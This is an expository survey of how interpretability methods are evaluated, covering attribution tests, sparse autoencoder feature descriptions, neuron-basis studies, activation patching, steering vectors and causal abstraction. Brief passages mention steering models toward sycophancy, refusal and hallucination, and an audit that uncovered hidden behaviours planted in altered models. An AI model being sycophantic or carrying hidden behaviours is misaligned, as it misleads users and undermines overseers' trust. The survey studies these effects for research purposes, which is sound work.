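Deletion tests are also less informative when the model already knows the subject. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes sentences from the source material for short biographies and checks whether the model still writes the same text. The removal has a limited effect whichever attribution method chose the sentences, because the model can write plausible text from memory. The study also compares the new output with the old by cosine similarity, which gives higher scores to methods that match words because of the overlap in wording. One of these methods only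 looks for source sentences that share strings with the output, so it needs no information about how the model produced that output.

Attributions for features inside a model can also be unreliable guides to what those features do. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions for 116 sparse autoencoder features with the effects of changing those features. SHAP and integrated gradients had correlations of about 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, which is better than chance but weak. With a linear probe, the correlation with the direction of the effects was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The probe's own weights, which take no extra computation, had a correlation of 0.41. Bilodeau and colleagues had used their theorem to warn about inferring the direction of an effect from the sign of an attribution.

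*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions for a faithful attribution. It must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in those ways. Ordinary gradient methods fail the first condition, and ordinary removal methods fail the second. The paper proposes training the language model on altered inputs from the start, much as Hase and colleagues did with classifiers. This doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

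### Which of the analogy test's faults affect attribution?

Similarity is the most serious problem, because a map can look convincing just by outlining the input, and shared wording can raise a score, regardless of what the model does. As with the analogy test, the remedy is to run an edge detector, a string matcher or a random ranking through the same evaluation and report the difference between its score and the attribution method's. Hooker and colleagues did this and found that popular methods had no advantage.

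Easy test cases are almost as serious a problem. Attribution methods look better, or more alike, when the test is a photo with one centred object, a one-word shortcut or a visible watermark than they do on harder material. The ranking of methods also changes with the network and the task, so a method's good result on BERT is weak evidence of how it will perform on an LSTM, and probably on a current language model too.

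The analogy tests' practice of barring certain answers matters least here, since most attribution tests let a method give any pixel or word the top score. Hase and colleagues made an exception for tasks that combine a question with a document by never removing words from the question, so their results don't show how the methods treat those words. A test described in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) is closer to the old rule. It scores a method by whether its attributions add up to the change in the model's output. SHAP and integrated gradients pass automatically because their formulas guarantee the sum, just as the analogy program couldn't answer "king" because a programmer had ruled it out.

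## Do descriptions of sparse autoencoder features pass tests that random features fail?

Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features do better than descriptions of completely random features on at least one test, but the usual tests do not reliably distinguish them from descriptions of features with a large random component. Descriptions score almost as well when researchers keep an autoencoder's directions close to random ones. In many settings, they also score about as well when researchers train the autoencoder on a language model with random weights. This is partly because the scoring method mostly measures whether a description can be used to tell texts that activate a feature from unrelated texts.

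### How an autoencoder learns features

An SAE takes a vector of activations x from one layer of a language model and converts it into a much longer vector z, whose entries are the strengths of the features. It then rebuilds x from z. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which determines which features are active and how strongly. The function f typically sets negative values to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up these directions in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average of

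‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ. If λ is 0.1, a reconstruction with a squared error of 1.0 and strengths that add up to 4 has a loss of 1.4. A more accurate one with a squared error of 0.8 and strengths that add up to 10 has a loss of 1.8, so training favours the first reconstruction. Some newer sparse autoencoders, such as TopK, drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

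A sparse autoencoder's loss has no term for meaning, just as word2vec's has none for parallel offsets. Researchers hope that a language model combines only a few concepts at a time, so that the directions giving the sparsest description of its activations will be the concepts themselves.

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. They built vectors of 100 numbers by combining directions from a fixed set of 3,200, with an average of 20 active in each vector, and trained four types of SAE on them. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types accounted for about 67% of the variance in the data but found almost none of the directions; BatchTopK found only 3. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most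 frequent ones. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

### From a feature to a score

A trained SAE has tens of thousands of features, identified only by numbers, so researchers use language models to describe them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely used pipeline for this:

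1. Run the model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of text, and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a second language model 40 short excerpts that activate the feature, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for a description of what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a scorer, also a language model, along with new excerpts, only some of which activate the feature.

In the version called detection, the scorer judges whether each excerpt activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer judges whether those tokens fit the description.

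SAEBench, a set of tests that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, includes a detection score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes it as

score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷ_m = y_m]

Here M is the number of excerpts, y_m is 1 if excerpt m activates the feature and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_m is the scorer's prediction. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gets 0.5 when half of the excerpts activate the feature.

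Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular texts. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, and detection scores had one of 0.59. Descriptions with high scores therefore tend to be ones that people find convincing, which is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

### Unrelated texts are easy to reject

Paulo and colleagues illustrate their pipeline with a feature described as responding to words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Excerpts that activate it include "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The data also contain excerpts such as "frozen pizzas, snacks". A scorer can tell the two kinds apart without knowing whether the feature responds to all movement, only to backward movement, or only to a few particular verbs.

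A description that is too broad loses points only if the test includes texts that fit the description but don't activate the feature. Random sampling rarely produces such texts. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. The site described one feature as web development instructions, but texts written to fit that description did not activate the feature at all, because it responded to code in one programming language, Dart. The site described another feature as third-person singular verbs, but the trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. A test with random texts could still give "web development" a good score, because that description would separate Dart code from recipes and match reports.

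Random sampling therefore leaves out the most tempting wrong answers, much as the rule against input words did in the analogy test.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter design. It tests descriptions of each feature on up to 50 texts that activate the feature, 50 random texts that don't, and up to 50 "harder negatives", which don't activate the feature but do activate another with a similar direction. Two language models each write descriptions and test the other's. For the Dart feature, the harder negatives might include code in other languages, and the description "web development" would then lead to many errors. Separate scores for the two kinds of inactive text show how much of a result depends on rejecting texts that are easy to rule out.

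The balance between activating and inactive texts in these tests also makes descriptions look better than they are. Paulo and colleagues estimate that fewer than 0.01% of the relevant contexts activate a given feature. Suppose a feature is active in 100 out of a million excerpts, and its description lets the scorer correctly classify 95% of the activating excerpts and 95% of the inactive ones. The scorer would find 95 of the 100 activating excerpts but wrongly flag nearly 50,000 others. Only about one in 500 of the flagged excerpts would activate the feature.

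Detection, which sorts texts into active and inactive, also ignores how strongly the feature activates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested this with 80 artificial features. Each had two descriptions that agreed on which scenes activated the feature but disagreed on which of those scenes activated it more strongly. Detection cannot, in principle, tell such descriptions apart. A method that compares strengths scored 0.42 higher than detection at identifying the right description, with credit for ties.

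### What the strongest examples leave out

Researchers often interpret a feature or neuron from the texts that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) showed how this can mislead. In one dataset, the top sentences for neuron 221 in the language model BERT suggested a simple interpretation involving song titles. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences for the same neuron had nothing to do with song titles. Each list looked coherent, so a researcher with only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt the interpretation it suggested.

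One explanation in the study is that some patterns are specific to a dataset and don't hold across the model. A dataset covers only some of the possible inputs, and the few sentences that lie furthest along a direction may share a topic that is irrelevant to that direction in other datasets.

Paulo and colleagues measured a related problem within a single dataset. They wrote some descriptions from the strongest examples and others from examples across the whole range of strengths, then tested both kinds on ten levels of activation. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were more specific and better at rejecting inactive texts, but they missed more of the weaker activations. Descriptions based on the whole range were sometimes too vague to be useful. A test that used only the strongest examples would not have shown that the first kind missed weaker activations.

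Some features are also easier to understand by their effects than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because no simple description covers the texts that activate it. A low detection score, like a low analogy score, can therefore mean that the test missed a real regularity.

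### Scoring without reading the description

Linzen's ONLY-B baseline answered analogy questions without using the example pair. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) similarly looked for rules that score well on tests of feature descriptions without using the description or even the text. Chen used Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing results for 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 features.

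The site had cut its activating excerpts to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activation, so the peak was on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. The ninth token was nearly always marked in the activating excerpts and almost never in the inactive ones. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive excerpts) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

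Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks on inactive excerpts had been in random positions, the rule would have scored 0.880. Another rule, which only counts the marks, scored 0.969 regardless of their positions.

Chen also proved a limit on what any such rule can achieve:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + TV)

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distributions of marks in active and inactive excerpts differ. If the distributions are identical, TV is 0 and no rule based on marks alone can score above 0.5. Test makers could therefore remove the shortcut by marking inactive excerpts in the same way as active ones.

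The fact that a shortcut exists does not prove that the scorers used it. The ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer on only 16 excerpts for each scorer, and on those the language models rarely gave the same wrong answer. Their scores probably reflect the descriptions to a large extent, but a high score alone cannot establish that on these data.

Better evidence comes from excerpts that Chen cut at random points. A commercial model called Jev used descriptions of 49 features to predict their activation on each token. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations, compared with 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features. Shuffling keeps the wording of the descriptions and changes only which feature each one is paired with, much as pairing consistency did for offsets. The descriptions therefore contain information about their features, though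 the predictions leave most of the variation in activation unexplained.

### Features from a random language model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with versions whose weights were random but had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. They trained SAEs on both versions, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and had Llama 3.1 70B describe and score them.

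The trained and random versions had similar fuzzing scores in many settings, and their results overlapped for the largest model. A further control failed, with scores near chance. It used the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so two occurrences of "dog" had nothing in common.

The control suggests that a description can score well even if the feature reflects the input more than anything the network learned. A random network still starts from the same vector each time it processes "dog", and the random layers preserve some of that consistency. An SAE can then learn a feature for "dog", which a language model can describe accurately.

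Unlike the saliency maps that survived randomisation, the features themselves may be quite different, because Heap and colleagues trained new SAEs for each network and compared average scores. To find out, they measured how concentrated each feature's activation was on particular tokens:

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

where p_t is token t's share of the feature's total activation on the texts that activate it most. A feature that responds only to "dog" has an entropy H of 0. One that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, which is what one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

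Heap and colleagues' result means that a high average score does not show that SAEs have found learned features in a trained model. They stress that it does not mean SAEs fail to find such features. In the smallest Pythia models, though, random versions scored noticeably worse than trained ones, and Anthropic had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model. SAEs also extracted much more structure from trained networks than from random ones in models trained on records of chess games, where useful concepts need not correspond to single tokens.

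### Partly random autoencoders

Paulo and colleagues compared a trained SAE with one left at its random starting values. They changed features while the language model was writing and scored how well a description fitted the effect on the text. The trained features scored higher, especially when the changes were strong. Korznikov and colleagues built three harder comparisons, in which training could change only some of the SAE:

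- The frozen decoder keeps every feature's direction at its random starting value.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only as long as its cosine with the starting value stays at 0.8 or above.
- The frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine which inputs activate each feature, and learns only the activation threshold and the decoder.

They trained these SAEs, each with 73,728 features, on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. GPT-4o-mini then described 200 random features from each SAE, and they scored every description on 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 random texts that don't. For BatchTopK, fully trained features averaged 0.90 and soft-frozen ones 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

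The soft-frozen SAE is only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length for training to choose, and training can change the encoder without limit. The score of 0.88 shows that a feature's direction can stay close to a random one without lowering the score much, but it doesn't show that a random feature gets a good description. The frozen encoder is a fairer test of that, and most of its features did badly. The difference of 0.02 is therefore stronger evidence against using the score to judge whether directions are correct than against using the descriptions to tell when features are active.

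Partly random SAEs also did well on SAEBench's probing test. The test picks the feature that differs most between examples with and without a property, such as positive sentiment, and trains a probe on that one feature. The SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained SAE, and the one with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50. Because the test picks the best of 73,728 features instead of using one chosen in advance, it can select a feature that matches the property by chance, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some will among tens of thousands.

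They describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a rejection of SAEs, and offer the frozen versions as a minimum standard for new designs. Their description test used only random inactive texts, so harder negatives might separate trained SAEs from partly random ones more clearly.

### Would single neurons do as well?

Another baseline uses descriptions of the model's own neurons, the individual units in its hidden layers, instead of SAE features. Researchers had turned away from neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and argued that neurons are not natural units for human understanding.

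Early comparisons supported that decision. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the published form of Anthropic's 2024 work on the Golden Gate Bridge feature, found 100 random SAE features significantly more interpretable than 100 random neurons. Paulo and colleagues also found much higher scores for SAE features than for neurons. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), neurons scored between 0.565 and 0.667 on the detection test in ordinary small models, and 0.866 in a model designed so that only a few neurons are active at a time.

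Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing how a model produces an answer. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find early examples of apparently mixed neurons and now considers that evidence misread. One neuron, for instance, began by detecting "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last would call them unrelated.

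The 90% depends on judgements about what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Cammarata acknowledges this and offers the figure as a rough guide. A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gives a more testable result. A judge using descriptions written by AI research agents could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, so this score has the same weakness as the scores for SAE features.

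In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a report from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs mix software with the Bible, but its output is a single name. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates did not include "John". Part of the dispute over neurons is therefore about whether to describe what activates a neuron or what it adds to the output.

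A large model with clear neurons may still be hard to understand, because explaining one of its predictions may require a great many descriptions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their predictions nearly unchanged on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These results don't contradict the 90% estimate, which the research group plans to test separately.

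There is also evidence that some learned features closely match single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studied transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate the computation in one part of a layer. Across 13 public transcoders, a substantial fraction of the features active in late layers had such a match. The other features varied more between training runs and had moved less from their random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues had noticed that SAE directions also stay near their starting values while the loss levels off. If a feature changes with each training run, its description may be accurate but tell researchers little about the model.

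### The case for autoencoders

The strongest reason to use an SAE is that it needs no list of concepts. To train a probe for deception, a researcher must first define deception and collect examples. An SAE produces features without labeled examples, and early SAEs trained on small models had features for DNA sequences and legal terminology. Someone searching for unexpected concepts can treat a description as a lead and test it further, so an imprecise description wastes time but need not lead to a false conclusion.

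That use depends on whether the SAE finds concepts nobody has thought of. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs missed the rare directions, and an unknown concept is perhaps more likely to be rare than common. Neurons are also an alternative to SAEs for this use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had altered.

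Simpler methods are hard to beat when the concept is known in advance. Korznikov and colleagues cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025), a study of probing, as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly across tasks, and AxBench (Wu et al., 2025), a test of concept detection and steering, as evidence that they underperform in applications. Shone and Dunlap found a similar limitation in neurons, which usually detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results weaken the case for using SAEs to detect known concepts, but they matter less for discovering new ones, because nobody can label examples of a concept they don't yet have.

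### Near misses, single words and averages

Restricted answers are the most serious of the three faults in descriptions of SAE features. A test that uses only random inactive texts as negatives cannot distinguish "web development" from "Dart code", a difference that matters to anyone who relies on the description. Harder negatives are easy to add because researchers can use the SAE to find texts that activate similar features.

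Plain similarity in the analogy tests also has a counterpart here, in features that respond to a single word. Such a feature can have an accurate description even in a random network, so the description is weak evidence of anything the model learned. Comparisons with random networks show how common this problem is, and shuffling the descriptions tests whether the scorer uses them at all. Chen's result with shuffled descriptions is the best sign that the scores carry some information.

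There is less evidence on easy categories. Most studies report an average over 100 or 200 randomly sampled features, which mixes single-word features with more abstract ones. The rising entropy in trained models suggests that this mixture changes from layer to layer, so two layers with the same average may contain very different features. Scoring single-word and abstract features separately would show the difference, as scoring each type of relation did for the analogy test.

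## Do interventions on the model escape these faults?

Interventions on the model only partly escape these faults. They can show whether a model uses what a probe finds, but researchers often score them by comparing only two possible answers, and an intervention can produce the expected answer through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

Interventions are needed because probes can detect information that a model doesn't need for its task, as Ravichander and colleagues found with tense. If a model does rely on some information, removing that information should make the model worse at its task, and replacing it with another value should change the answer in a predictable way.

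### Removing what a probe found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties, one at a time, from the activations that BERT uses to predict words:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project the activations onto the directions that the probe ignores. If W is the probe's matrix of weights and h the activations, the projection P makes WPh = 0.
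3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the altered activations.

BERT got about 94% of the words right before any removal. As a control, the researchers also removed an equal number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
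|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts of phrases | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Dependency labels | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes found phrase boundaries far more often than guessing would, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. There is good evidence that BERT uses parts of speech, because removing that information did much more damage than removing random directions. The evidence is weak for dependency labels, which describe how a word relates to the word it depends on, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions at random did almost as much damage as removing the label information.

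Whether a removal looks harmless depends on the test. In these runs, BERT could see the word it had to name, although the word is hidden during training. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and it may remove correlated properties.

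### Patching one sentence

Activation patching replaces activations instead of erasing them. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs of a model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome".
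3. In the patched run, it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activations of one component, such as one layer, with those saved from the clean run.

If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where the landmark is. Repeating the third run for every component identifies the important ones.

Many studies measure success by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score, before softmax, that a model gives a possible next token.

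LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome)

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

The effect is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the gap of the clean run.

This measure ignores every answer except two, whereas the analogy test barred only three words from a large vocabulary. The following logits are invented to show what can go wrong:

| Run | "the" | "Paris" | "Rome" | Paris − Rome |
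|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 9 | 3 | 7 | −4 |
| Patched | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The model's top answer is "the" in all three runs, even though the effect is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 75%, which looks like strong evidence that the component controls the answer. If these were the only three tokens, the patch would raise the probability of "Paris" from 0.2% to 4.7%.

Real models can behave like this. GPT-2 XL averaged only 49.0% accuracy on the 145 pairs of facts that Zhang and Nanda used, so another token often came first even without corruption. The gap still shows a real change in the model's preference between two cities. Researchers can also count how often the top answer changes to check whether that preference affects the model's output.

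Zhang and Nanda nevertheless recommend the logit difference over the probability of the right answer. A component that raises the scores of all names equally doesn't change the logit difference, so researchers won't mistake it for one that picks out the right name. Using probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In one task, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. As a result, measuring probability didn't reveal a component that earlier research had found to be harmful.

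The metric also affected which token position seemed to hold a fact. Zhang and Nanda compared patches at the last token of a landmark's name with patches at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping in another landmark, patching the last token had 4.33 times the effect of patching the middle ones by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. When they added random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token mattered more by probability but less by logit difference.

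Noise has the same drawback as the greyed-out pixels in attribution tests, so Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in similar words where possible.

### Steering towards a letter

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A common method averages the differences between activations on paired examples with and without the behaviour, much as Drozd and colleagues averaged offsets. Researchers often test the result with multiple-choice questions. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) explains that they do so because open-ended answers are hard to score objectively and because earlier studies had found that multiple-choice and open-ended tests generally agree.

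A vector built from multiple-choice questions may favour a letter instead of a meaning. To test this, Gao, Peng and colleagues (*What Does Activation Steering Control?*, 2026) built vectors from questions about social behaviour in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. If the vector for "expected" captures the meaning, it should favour whichever letter now stands for "expected".

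Averaged over four models, the vectors mostly shifted answers towards the old letters. Across five reassignments, the shift towards the old letter was between 3.00 and 4.13 on a log-probability scale, and the shift towards the intended meaning was between −0.97 and 2.18. The shift towards the old letter almost vanished when Gao and colleagues built the vectors from activations recorded before the answer options appeared. On another dataset, about whether actions are good or bad, the vectors shifted answers more towards the intended meaning than towards the old letter under all five reassignments.

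*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reduces this problem by randomly assigning the right answer to A or B. Its multiple-choice test still compares only the scores of those two letters, but the test is a secondary check on results from open-ended answers.

Multiple-choice scores can also be misleading about what a model will write. When Gao and colleagues tested published vectors on two Llama-2 models, the refusal vector strongly affected the choice between A and B but did not increase refusals in written answers. The vector for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, increased sycophancy in written answers but not in the multiple-choice test.

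*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) chose steering settings on multiple-choice questions, applied them to open-ended questions, and found similar differences between behaviours. The table gives the average score for each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

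Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Hallucination, or making things up, increased whichever way the researchers steered. Part of that increase may come from the scoring. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that strong steering often produces garbled text, which a language model acting as judge can wrongly score as hallucination.

Multiple-choice tests may be good enough for choosing a steering method. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), averaging the differences worked best on most datasets in both kinds of test. Agreement on the best method is a weaker result than predicting whether a particular vector will make a model refuse more often.

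### The right answer by the wrong route

A patch can have exactly the predicted effect for a misleading reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The unit h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

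Patching along a direction v, a vector of length 1, changes only the part of the activations that lies along v:

h_patched = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

If v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, then h′ is (5, 0, 5), h is (1, 0, 1), and the patched activations are (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5, but h₃ still has its old value. The patch used the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, which the network never does by itself.

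Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben sat down, and Ben passed the salt to", where the right answer is "Ann". They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it has the desired effect, here making the model prefer "Ben". They applied it to one feed-forward layer, which earlier research had found to contribute little to the task, and to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

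| Patch | Reduction in the gap between the names | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

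The disconnected part of a direction plays the role of h₁. In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on this part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after giving the layer random weights.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that the direction of h₃, the faithful one in the tiny network, fails the same test. When its disconnected part is removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8. They also regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and they criticise the use of the gap because it can shrink by about half without changing the answer, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

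Makelov and colleagues had defended using the gap because several components often share a task, so three patches with this effect would together change the answer. But the example from Wu and colleagues shows why a percentage of the gap should be reported with the count of flipped answers. Their objection about h₃ is also a good reason not to make removing the disconnected part the only test. The results for the whole layer and for random weights don't depend on that test, and still suggest that the trained direction created an effect that the layer does not normally have. Both groups agree that the residual stream carries the information about the names' positions.

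In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues patched feed-forward layers to change facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Many of the patches changed the model's answer, but not after the researchers removed the disconnected part of each direction. Counting changed answers would therefore not have been a sufficient test. Wu and colleagues reply that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and would probably fail on others.

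### Where a fact is and where editing works

Researchers sometimes infer that a layer stored a fact because editing that layer's weights changed the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew. They located each fact by patching, then used an editing method called ROME to replace it with a false one. On average, edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the largest possible rise in the false answer's probability, and edits at every other layer they tested except the last achieved more than 96%.

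Knowing where patching had located a fact barely helped to predict whether an edit would work. At layer 6, the patching results and edit success had a correlation of −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the patching results raised this to 94.8%.

Edits that succeed at almost every layer leave little variation for location to explain, but Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and the patching results added at most 3.2 percentage points. An edit at one layer can apparently override information from others, so a successful edit shows that researchers can change a fact at that layer, but not that the model stored it there.

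Makelov and colleagues suggest that ROME's edits may work by activating a normally inactive pathway. They imitated these edits with changes along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, success fell below 0.001, where 1 is complete success.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

Some researchers go beyond locating information and claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. In causal abstraction, they match the algorithm's intermediate variables to parts of the activations. An algorithm for the Ann and Ben task might first record the order of the names and then use that order to choose the answer. An alignment map φ rewrites the activations h as φ(h), in which one block of numbers stands for the recorded order. The test has four steps:

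1. Run the network on two sentences and apply φ to the activations from both.
2. Replace the block from one sentence with the block from the other.
3. Convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and let the network finish.
4. Check whether its answer matches what the algorithm gives after the same swap.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if φ can be any invertible function, this test can match almost any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has activations leading to each possible answer. Because the activations then identify the input, and so determine what the algorithm would do, φ can be built to give activations that produce the algorithm's answer. Pimentel and colleagues' perfect probe could recover a sentence from its activations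 for the same reason.

On the name task, flexible maps fitted language models with random weights in 100% of cases. They also fitted partly trained models that could not yet do the task. The test allowed only the first tokens of people's names as answers, so it excluded any other word the model might have ranked higher.

Researchers usually make the test informative by assuming that networks encode information linearly and allowing only linear maps. In the largest model tested, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. But Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify the assumption, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so even linear maps may learn part of the task.

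*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that linear maps have been criticized both as too permissive and as too restrictive. According to the paper, no large pretrained language model was known to store a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Linearity is therefore a reasonable working assumption for language models, but a study that tries only linear maps cannot compare them with non-linear ones.

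Testing a map on new inputs is a useful check that does not require linearity. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored poorly. Their theorem guarantees that a matching map exists, but not that it will work on inputs outside its training data.

### What interventions add

Interventions provide causal evidence that probe accuracy and feature descriptions cannot. If removing information doesn't hurt the model's performance, that is evidence that the model doesn't need the information at that point. A patch that flips the answer shows that the changed activations can control the answer. Showing that they normally control it requires further comparisons, such as patching the whole component, using random weights and testing on new names.

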